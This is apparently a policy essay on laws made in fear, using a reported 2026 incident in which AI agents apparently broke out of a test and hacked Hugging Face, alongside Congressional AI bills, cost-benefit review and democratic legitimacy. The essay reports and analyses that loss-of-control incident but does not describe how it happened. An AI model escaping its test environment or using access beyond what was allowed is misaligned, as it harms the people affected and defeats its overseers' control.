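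The sponsors hadn't heard of the breach when they wrote the draft of 13 July, so the mismatch doesn't show that they misunderstood it. The engineers' dam bill had the same problem, as it was ready in time but concerned a different fault. The exemption also has a purpose, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and might otherwise have to report every successful test. Congress could solve the problem by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

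A kill switch would also have been of limited use until someone knew which system to switch off. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's statement that its models were involved. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem, because its standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict even a developer's internal use of a model. But the secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the theft of some credentials would hardly qualify. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress sets a similarly high bar. The government could ask a judge to block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion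 in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, as did xAI founder Elon Musk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AI-related shares fell worldwide two days later.

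Some reports gave Coxon more credit than the breach. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated Senate talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a safety bill. LaCasse was summarising a Semafor report, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), which makes a weaker claim. Gold wrote that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but described the bill as already in the works.

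There is good evidence that the talks began before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, more than five weeks earlier, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks immediately after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). The resignation may have made the bill more urgent, but it can't have been the original reason for it. The breach might have been the reason, since Klobuchar spoke nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, but nobody in these reports says so.

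Coxon's warning contained little new evidence about the risk. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4 a year earlier. But the warning, unlike the breach, came with a person reporters could name, and he had given up his job. The executives' agreement is also weak evidence, because they spoke within days of each other and all had an incentive to look responsible.

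OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." "Policy window" is Kingdon's term for a brief opportunity to push a proposal.

The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that companies were taking reasonable care. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), part of the measure would also block some state laws. The agreement later stalled. Newsquawk, a market news service, reported that Punchbowl's sources blamed disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

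### No federal statute by early December

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law in response to the breaches. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI in the first days of December found no clear consensus in Congress about what a law should contain.

Congress had little time to pass an AI bill. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 days between 21 July and the end of the year when both the House and Senate would be working. The House then left in mid-September until after the elections. Prospects were poor even before the breach. Senator Maria Cantwell answered a question about passing an AI bill in 2026 with "It's June," according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, published early that month.

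President Trump was another obstacle. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and suggested that the government already had the powers it needed. Two weeks later he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. It relies on internal and external auditors and is voluntary, like his order of 2 June, so the breach did little to change his approach.

Some state laws that look like responses to the breach were already in progress before it. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a transparency law for the largest AI models, in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California's two laws on AI auditors came on 9 September, after the breach, so the breach could have helped them. But their deadlines are 2028 and 2029, which suggests that legislators weren't reacting to an emergency. Neither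 California law contains the shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The Nvidia scandal and chip exports

Congress responded faster to a different AI story. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former employer, a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, as Lau and colleagues recount.

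By 3 December, 35 days after the story broke, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it shortly before a televised hearing with Huang. The bills weren't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, had been in committee for more than four months.

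The scandal involved a famous man, a suspected spy and a foreign rival, but no deaths and no sympathetic victim, so Congress can act on a harm that has neither. Vividness only partly explains the response, because the three bills had been in progress for months and could be attached to a must-pass bill. Trump had also said repeatedly that China shouldn't get Nvidia's most advanced chips, whereas he opposed new rules on AI safety.

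In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. If the scandal explains why the outcome differed in 2026, it probably did so by weakening Nvidia's influence. But the cost of such a measure to Nvidia had also fallen by then. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and it had stopped selling the most advanced chips it was allowed to ship there.

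### Polls and the midterm elections

It is hard to tell from the polls whether the breach changed public opinion. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their systems. The press release came out two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before it. In a September Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

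The two polls used different questions, so their results don't show that concern fell from 86% to 64%. Someone who is happy with the pace of development could still find a shutdown requirement sensible. We also can't separate the breach's effect on the September poll from the effect of whatever else people had heard about AI by then. To find out whether Americans took the breach as a warning, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in June and in August.

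On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues read a similar NBC figure as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. But the question combined two subjects, so voters who feared extinction from AI, voters who feared higher electricity bills from a nearby data centre, and voters who wanted more data centres would all have given the same answer.

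Data centres probably accounted for much of the 56%. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. Because each data centre is in a particular district, the issue has a local constituency, which loss of control lacks.

### Scoring the predictions

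The table of predictions in the discussion of deepfakes and chatbot deaths has no column for an actual failure of control. The Hugging Face breach fits best under "AI-aided attack with no named victim", although that column was meant for misuse. This gap is a flaw because it lets a scorer choose the column that gives the better score.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Attack with no named victim | Loss of control before any event |
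|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Mixed | Wrong for Hugging Face | No prediction |
| Number of bills | Right | Wrong for Hugging Face | Right |
| Content | Right | Partly right | Right |
| Enactment | Right in the states, mixed in Congress | Right so far | Right in Congress, wrong in three states |

For an attack with no named victim, the table predicted hearings within weeks and bills later, if at all. The espionage campaign of 2025 fitted that prediction, but after the Hugging Face breach, bills came before hearings. Two of them were already written before the breach, but the Stop Rogue AI Act and several others were not. Crowell & Moring's list includes two bills that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and one that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table predicted the reporting duties that appear in several bills,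 but not the shutdown orders or bans.

The last column fits the states poorly, because legislatures in California, New York and Illinois had passed binding safety laws before July 2026. Those laws mostly require disclosure, as predicted, but their passage shows that fear of a vivid disaster is not the only thing that produces AI law.

The prediction that Congress was unlikely to pass a law has held up best, but it has also had the least time to fail. It would be wrong if Congress passed a law aimed at the breach within a year, by July 2027. Only four and a half months have passed, which is a short time in American lawmaking. At the same point after the New Jersey school deepfakes became news, nobody had yet introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, still hoped in November to pass his bill before then.

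More time won't solve the problem of having only one case. Luca and colleagues could compare many mass shootings in different states. There is only one Congress, and within four months it faced the breach, Coxon's resignation, the executives' call for a slowdown and an election. Some of these probably influenced each other. People may have taken Coxon's warning more seriously because agents had already broken out of a test. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of the two mattered more.

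A second breach would be a better test because the bills are now public, so any changes to them would be visible. Congress may also learn more from a second breach, because more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus, which Moran co-chairs, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents soon after they happen and report to Congress. If its members amend the Kill Switch Act to cover failures that start inside a test, that will be better evidence of a response to the breach than the bill's arrival two days after the news.

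## Cost-benefit review and expert agencies as checks

Most proposals for restraining fear-driven law give part of the decision to people who have less reason to react to the latest disaster. Some would let experts set priorities, while others would only require officials to consider estimated costs and benefits before they act.

### Breyer's experts and the risk database

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court a year later, made the best-known proposal in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought agencies spent heavily on tiny risks because public alarm, Congress's reactions and shaky risk estimates reinforced each other. One of his cases was a waste dump in New Hampshire, where the parties were still disputing a final $9.3 million of cleanup. The extra work would have let children safely eat a little of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site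 was a swamp and no children played there.

Breyer wanted a small, prestigious group of career officials, with experience in several agencies and some distance from day-to-day politics, to compare risks. Kuran and Sunstein supported a similar group that could move money from small problems to large ones, but they put more weight than Breyer did on values that a death toll leaves out. They also wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public demands, partly so that agencies could work on serious risks the public was ignoring.

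Their other main proposal was a public website listing the probability of each risk, with a simple summary followed by technical detail. They preferred a private operator because the government would find it harder to seem impartial. The site would also publish the anonymous polls they recommended, alongside polls that identified respondents.

A website like this could correct availability errors, but not dread or probability neglect. It might also come too late. Kuran and Sunstein concede that apple growers might have had to give up Alar before any official investigation ended.

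By one estimate, the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money if it compared risks and spent where it would save the most lives. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling later objected that many of the environmental rules behind that estimate had never taken effect, so the government couldn't save money by dropping them. Comparing risks may still save lives, but the estimate of 60,000 is unreliable.

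### What cost-benefit analysis brings into view

After a disaster, people can easily picture the danger but not the costs and side effects of the remedy. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Sunstein argues that cost-benefit analysis is useful even to people who don't think efficiency is all that matters, because it makes officials consider the effects that people overlook when they rely on availability.

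Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a proposal to require small children to fly in their own safety seats. An analysis helped defeat it by finding that the rule would increase deaths, because some families would drive instead. Some travellers avoided planes after September 11, which shows why the risk of people switching to driving deserved attention.

### The American review process in late 2026

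Federal agencies write the detailed rules that put many statutes into effect. Their duty to analyse the costs and benefits of those rules comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). A rule needs a full analysis if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or seriously harm part of it. Other significant rules need a lighter assessment.

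The agency then sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA generally has up to 90 days to review it, and outsiders can ask for a meeting, as The Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) explains. OIRA can send a rule back if the agency hasn't shown that the benefits justify the costs.

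In 2025, the Trump White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* extended review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) to historically independent agencies. That May, OIRA finished its first review of an FCC rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The FCC had not needed OIRA's approval when it ruled on the fake Biden call in 2024.

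Trump also withdrew the Biden administration's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) recounts, and the budget office went back to the 2003 version. This matters for distant disasters because the 2023 guidance discounted future harm at 2% a year for most purposes, while the 2003 guidance uses 3% and 7%. Damage of $1 billion fifty years from now counts as about $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%.

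Agencies must now also take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one and stay within a cost allowance, according to Americans for Prosperity's *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, which praises the policy. These limits apply regardless of a rule's benefits, so they can delay good rules as easily as bad ones. The National Law Review reports that deregulatory actions get a faster review, with a presumptive deadline of 28 days. As a result, a check meant to slow hasty decisions now slows new restrictions more than it slows their removal.

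### Why Congress escapes review

None of this binds Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that even the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, doesn't explicitly require cost-benefit analysis. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what many bills would cost, but it doesn't normally weigh those costs against the harm a bill would prevent.

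Congress can also write a requirement into law before an agency analyzes its costs and benefits. In September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train in Los Angeles and killed 25 people. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring railways to install automatic braking systems on many lines. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the systems would cost about twenty times the benefits it could measure, but it had to issue the rule anyway. Similarly, the FTC can't replace the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline with a longer one, even if it finds a longer one would work better.

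Courts can strike down an agency's rule if it is arbitrary, and Kuran and Sunstein hoped judges would use this power against rules that do more harm than good. But judges can't use it to overturn a requirement that Congress wrote into a statute. Mannix and Dooling argue in *Codifying the Cost-Benefit State* that judges also lack clear standards for deciding whether an agency's analysis is good enough.

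### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After September 11, the United States strengthened cockpit doors and put many more armed marshals on flights. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, compared the two measures in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008). They assumed that all the new security measures together prevented 300 deaths a year, the equivalent of a September 11 attack every decade. On that assumption, the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and the marshals $180 million.

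The same figures can show how likely an attack must be for a measure to pay for itself. The break-even number of attacks a year is C ÷ (r × L), where C is the measure's yearly cost, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss from one successful attack. The table uses Stewart and Mueller's costs and risk reductions and assumes a loss of $50 billion for illustration.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even point |
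|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | One attack in about 208 years |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | About 1.1 attacks a year |

The last column counts attacks that would succeed without the measure. Nobody knows how often such attacks would happen, but one in two centuries is plausible, while one every year is hard to believe. In a 2013 study using a higher cost for the marshals, Stewart and Mueller found that the marshals would break even only if there were more than two such attacks a year.

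The share of risk removed is the weak point because it is a judgement, not a measurement. Stewart and Mueller gave the marshals a low figure partly because passengers would now fight hijackers themselves. If marshals removed 10% of the risk, they would break even at one attack about every five and a half years. Marshals could also help justify their cost by reassuring nervous travellers enough to fly instead of driving. If each life is valued at $10 million, preventing 90 road deaths a year in this way would cover the cost, but there is no good evidence that marshals have this effect.

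### Pricing lives

Agencies usually infer the value of a life from how much money people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 more in pay for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. An agency would then count each death that a rule prevents as a $10 million benefit.

In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling criticised the practice of valuing lives by the extra pay workers accept for risky jobs. They argued that workers may not know the risk or may have no better job available, and that their accepting a risk doesn't justify imposing it on somebody else. They also argued that benefits without a price tend to be left out of the total. In a later article with Rachel Massey, they argued that cost-benefit analysis would have counted against the first limits on lead in petrol in the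 1970s, because the evidence of harm was still limited. Kuran and Sunstein cite the removal of lead as a case that cost-benefit analysis amply justified, but the best-known analysis supporting it was done in the 1980s, with better data.

Cost-benefit analysis can leave out an important effect, as a recent tax rule shows. In 2024 the Treasury acted against a tax-avoidance strategy and expected to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of this, its analysis included $163 million in lower compliance costs but no lost revenue. Leiserson (2026) explains in *Reforming regulation* that formal analysis treats taxes as a transfer, in which one side's gain cancels the other's loss.

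A government that refuses to price lives still has to choose how to protect them, since money spent on air marshals can't also pay for safer roads. The better lesson from Ackerman and Heinzerling is that a cost-benefit review should list the effects nobody could price beside the total, and that readers should distrust the total when that list is long.

### Experts who follow the public

If officials share the public's biases, as Viscusi and Gayer argue, expert agencies may not correct the public's mistakes. Sunstein describes how the EPA compared its experts' ranking of health risks with the public's in the late 1980s. The public ranked hazardous waste sites and radioactive waste among its top five concerns, but the experts rated neither as high. The public put indoor radon near the bottom of its list, though the experts considered it a high risk. The EPA found that its own policies and spending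 seemed to follow the public's ranking.

The agency had the expert knowledge Breyer wanted but wasn't free to act on it. His group might have done better if Congress had let it move the money.

Viscusi and Gayer also warn that narrow specialists can be overconfident. They found that agencies justified energy-efficiency standards mainly by claiming that buyers irrationally ignored future savings on their bills. If that claim is wrong, the benefits are much smaller than estimated, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it depends on the claim.

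### When nobody knows the probability

Cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of probability, and some catastrophes have no reliable one. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ordinary analysis of climate change could go badly wrong for this reason. Because there is little data on extreme outcomes, their estimated probability falls slowly as they get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

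For example, suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, one that kills 10,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and so on. Each size adds 10 expected deaths a year. An analyst who stops at disasters that kill 100,000 will count 30 expected deaths a year, while one who continues to a billion will count 70, more than half of them from disasters that nobody has data on.

If the distribution of disaster sizes has a thin tail, the chances soon fall much faster than the death tolls rise. If disasters that kill 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people had chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, they would add 10, 1 and 0.001 expected deaths, and the analyst could safely leave out anything larger.

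Weitzman showed that under some assumptions the expected loss from a fat tail has no upper limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only if people would give up almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of total ruin. Weitzman accepted that a realistic calculation needs a cap on the loss, but the result then depends heavily on where the cap is set. His argument is a good reason not to ignore the worst cases, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on them.

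In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposed a catastrophic harm principle, under which governments should take the expected harm of a catastrophe seriously even when it is very unlikely. They should often pay extra for protection, as people do for insurance, because a huge disaster can also destroy a society's ability to recover. A government might therefore treat risk B's expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year as if it were 1,500. Sunstein adds that the government must count the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates. He gives no formula for the extra payment, so two governments could follow the principle and spend very different amounts.

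The break-even method is also useful for AI safety rules. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would cut the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It pays for itself if the catastrophe has a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000. A legislator can then judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly. But the one-tenth reduction is as uncertain as the probability, because nobody has seen such a rule prevent a catastrophe.

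### Sunset clauses

Legislatures can also check themselves with sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The renewal decision forces them to reconsider the law once the alarm has faded.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after September 11. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and extended the other two, which it then renewed several times with little change.

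The largest reform of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers came only after Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 showing that the government had used one of them, Section 215, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the powers came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. It let the remaining temporary powers lapse in March 2020. The expiry date gave reformers a deadline to bargain over, but for years they knew too little about how the government was using the powers to take advantage of it.

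Sunset clauses are less suited to laws against rare catastrophes, which would usually come up for renewal after years in which nothing had happened, when the danger was hard to picture and the law's costs were plain. A committee chair who can block a new bill can also block a renewal. Legislators who want a sunset clause in such a law could require a report on near misses before the vote, so that they don't have to rely on memory alone.

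### Inquiries before legislation

Another check is to investigate before legislating. In March 1996 a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. The British government set up an inquiry under a judge, Lord Cullen, who reported seven months later. He suggested requiring owners to disable their handguns when not using them and, as a fallback, banning individuals from keeping them, but the government banned most handguns anyway.

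The delay gave ministers better information without losing them the chance to legislate, though it didn't make them follow the advice. A British government with a majority can usually still pass its bill seven months later. The sponsor of a bill in Congress has less reason to expect that, so a fixed reporting date and a promised vote would matter more there.

### The House AI caucus

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on 19 November 2026, is a modest attempt at such a check. When assessing an incident, it plans to have developers, technical experts and officials brief members and suggest responses, according to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). It began with three co-chairs and 26 other members, of whom seven were Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety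 caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

The caucus is much weaker than the risk committee that Kuran and Sunstein wanted in Congress, which would have ranked many kinds of risk and had authority over laws and spending. A caucus is a voluntary group and can't order a company to hand over its records, and this one doesn't compare AI with other risks. It also intends to promote AI safety through op-eds and press events, which makes it an availability entrepreneur as well as an investigator. Its members may therefore find it awkward to announce that a frightening incident was minor.

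The caucus will also depend on companies for much of its information. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten representatives complained in September about "self-selected public reporting of incidents". They noted that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "less qualified" than the people building AI to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. If Congress does lack that expertise, that is a reason for it to hire its own experts.

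### Waiting for evidence about AI

In 2025 researchers argued over how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, published that January, called the problem an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They compared calls to wait with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which had also demanded more research. The comparison shows that such demands can be a delaying tactic, but not that they are one here. More usefully, they proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and let outsiders examine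 AI systems.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, wanted much the same. They argued in *Science* that July that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Several of them had worked on the expert report that preceded California's SB 53, whose reporting duties are an example of such policy.

The harder question is whether to restrict AI before the evidence arrives. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $20 billion of harm a year if a suspected danger is real, and a study will show in twelve months whether it is. If the danger is 10% likely to be real, acting now prevents an expected $2 billion of harm for $1 billion. If it is 2% likely, acting now prevents an expected $400 million, and it is better to wait. The case for acting first is weaker if legislators wouldn't repeal the restriction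 after a study found no danger. A sunset clause timed to the study would help.

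## Whether laws made in fear are democratically legitimate

Cost-benefit reviews and expert agencies reduce voters' influence over the law. This is easier to defend if frightened voters have no right to the laws they ask for. But a legislature that passes a popular law after a disaster seems to be doing what voters elected it to do.

### The sceptical argument

Sunstein has made the best-known case against laws that respond to public fear. It has two premises and a conclusion:

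1. Public fear of a risk often rests on factual error.
2. Laws should respond to people's values and to what they would want if they knew the facts, not to their mistakes.
3. So a law that responds to fear alone lacks full democratic warrant.

Suppose 70% of a town's voters want to close a waste site because they believe it causes 50 cancers a year, when it causes one every 20 years. If only half of them would still want it closed after learning this, informed support is 35%, and the closure has a majority only because voters are mistaken about the risk.

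This argument doesn't imply that experts should decide, since the town could hold a second vote after a public hearing on the evidence. Handing the decision to experts would also require showing that they know what the voters value, or that they would serve those values better than informed voters could. In his review of Slovic's work, Sunstein goes further, mostly siding with technocrats, who want government to follow the evidence, over populists, who want it to follow the public.

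He also quotes a populist reply from Senator Joseph Biden at Breyer's 1994 Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did, but still feared reactors more. Biden said they also knew that some of the money spent on intensive care for the elderly could save more children. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their priorities.

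Biden's reply works only if people know the figures, and in the studies of judged causes of death they often didn't. Slovic also compared the public's beliefs about chemicals with those of toxicologists, using statements such as "there is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent". Agreeing or disagreeing with such a statement expresses a belief about facts, not a value, and Sunstein considers many of the public's answers scientifically implausible.

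The first premise is therefore true of some fears, but it doesn't apply to every law that follows a shocking event. Voters who wanted a ban on sexual deepfakes may have had no idea how common such deepfakes were, but they didn't need to know. They could think it wrong to publish a fake nude of a classmate even if it happened only once.

### Values that a death count leaves out

Slovic defends the public by arguing that people mean more by "risk" than expected deaths. They also care whether those in danger consented to the risk and receive any of the benefits, and whether they can trust whoever manages the hazard. He wants risk regulation to be democratic as well as technical.

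Suppose mountaineering and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year. Someone could know this and still want to spend more to protect the plant's neighbours because, unlike the climbers, they didn't choose the danger and get no enjoyment from it. Trust also depends partly on evidence. If the company hid an earlier leak, its neighbours have good reason to doubt its estimate of the danger.

We can estimate how strong these values would have to be to justify a particular policy. On Stewart and Mueller's figures, air marshals cost about $180 million for each life saved. If an agency values preventing an ordinary death at $10 million, a voter who knew these figures and still wanted the marshals would have to value preventing a death by terrorism 18 times as highly. Some people may sincerely do so. But if most voters rejected that ratio when they saw it, their support for the marshals probably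 rested on a mistake about the risk.

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein grants that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard, but he argues that these values don't excuse ignoring the odds. Consent can explain why people would pay more to avoid an imposed risk than a chosen one. It can't so easily explain why people ignored a tenfold difference in the risk from nuclear waste, since someone else imposed the risk in both cases. A defender could say that imposing any risk without consent is wrong, however small the risk, but that would also make it wrong to drive near pedestrians, and few people want to ban driving.

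### Sunstein and Kahan on culture

The law professor Dan Kahan thought Sunstein had misunderstood where people's fears come from. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their view of a good society. They called this tendency cultural cognition. Their theory classifies people by whether they prefer a hierarchical or an equal society, and by whether they want individuals or the community to solve problems.

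Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* uses a school shooting as an example. People with egalitarian and communitarian values notice the dead children and become more worried about guns, while people with hierarchical and individualist values notice that the law stopped staff from bringing guns to school and become more worried about gun control. Kahan sees no reason to call either reaction biased. After the Parkland shooting, Florida adopted both kinds of remedy, raising the minimum age for buying a gun and later letting teachers carry guns.

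If beliefs about risk express values, experts who overrule those beliefs may also overrule the values. Kahan points out that some people object to nuclear power because it leaves toxic waste for later generations. An analyst can estimate the chance that those generations will find a solution, but that estimate doesn't settle whether it is right to leave them the problem. Experts know more about death rates than the public, but they have no special knowledge of which values the law should express.

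Kahan and his co-authors also offered what they thought was the best defence of Sunstein, which is that cost-benefit analysis might avoid conflict by letting a government regulate guns or pollution without declaring whose way of life is better. In a post on the law blog Balkinization (2005), Kahan suggested that this defence could be decisive. Sunstein himself defends the analysis on very different grounds, as a way to correct mistakes.

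In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited human reasoning, not an alternative to it. Cultural groups differ partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them, much as in a cascade. He accepted that officials shouldn't neglect people's values, but wrote that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews affect experts' judgements as well as the public's, and that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's view as poor reasoning. But they conceded that democracy doesn't require respect for every culturally grounded belief about risk, however mistaken.

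### What later experiments found

If Sunstein was right, people who think more carefully should agree more with experts and divide less often along cultural lines. Kahan described ten years of research on this question in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). The most reflective people were the most divided on climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

Surveys can't show why, so Kahan and his colleagues also ran experiments. In one, participants had to work out from a table whether a skin cream helped a rash. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 of 300 people who used the cream got better, as did 80 of 100 who didn't. The people who didn't use it did better, at 80% against 67%, but the cream can look effective because 200 is the biggest number. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to answer correctly.

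Other participants saw the same kind of table, but labeled as data on whether cities that restricted guns had less crime. In this version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. When it didn't, highly skilled participants did little or no better than the rest. They seem to have used their skill to check answers they disliked and accepted the ones they liked without checking.

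Kahan also describes a study of nanotechnology in which close to 90% of participants had an opinion on the technology's risks, although about 80% had heard little or nothing about it. Emotion had more influence on the opinions of people who knew more about nanotechnology, when it should have had less if it were only a substitute for information. Kahan says the study is not conclusive. For instance, people who already disliked the technology might have been more likely to read about it.

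These results weaken Sunstein's explanation more than his second premise. A careful thinker can still be wrong about how many people a hazard kills, and a government that acts on that false belief may still harm people. But the results also weaken one argument for expert rule. Defenders of expert agencies often say the agencies give people the rules they would want on reflection. If reflection makes people more confident in their side's view, they may never want those rules.

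The theory also does not cover every fear. In the United States there is little cultural conflict over food colouring, mobile phone radiation or genetically modified food. On those subjects, people who know more science tend to agree more with scientists, whatever their values, as Sunstein would expect.

A more useful question about a particular law is whether its supporters would still want it if they accepted the facts. Suppose a group wants to ban a factory's emissions and then accepts that they are harmless. If the group drops its demand, the demand was based on an error. If it still wants the ban, it may really want to punish an industry it dislikes, which is a poor reason for a safety law. But if the emissions are harmful and the group only overestimated the harm, it could reasonably still want the ban because it cares more about health than about cheap goods.

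Nobody can directly observe what people would want if they knew the facts. Sunstein hopes cost-benefit analysis can approximate those wishes by combining scientific estimates of risk with the amounts people will pay to reduce it. But those amounts can contain the same errors he wants to remove. In his Chicago study of arsenic, the average amounts people would pay after reading the plain description work out to $71 million per cancer prevented for the smaller risk but only $19.4 million for the larger one. Erman and Möller report that the philosopher Andreas Christiansen examined Sunstein's claim that cost-benefit analysis corrects for bias and found it unconvincing.

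Kahan and his co-authors would rather change how people receive the evidence. In one experiment, people with hierarchical and individualist values took a study of climate danger more seriously if they had first read that geoengineering, the deliberate use of technology to cool the planet, might be part of the answer. They no longer had to choose between the evidence and their belief in private enterprise. A legislature could use this technique in its hearings, though a campaigner could also use it to win support for a bad bill.

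### Fear and blame as reasons for a law

Fear is unpleasant even when it is mistaken. In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the law professor Matthew Adler argued that agencies should count fear as a harm, much as they count headaches and coughs. Agencies would estimate how many days of fear a rule prevents and multiply that number by a price per day taken from surveys.

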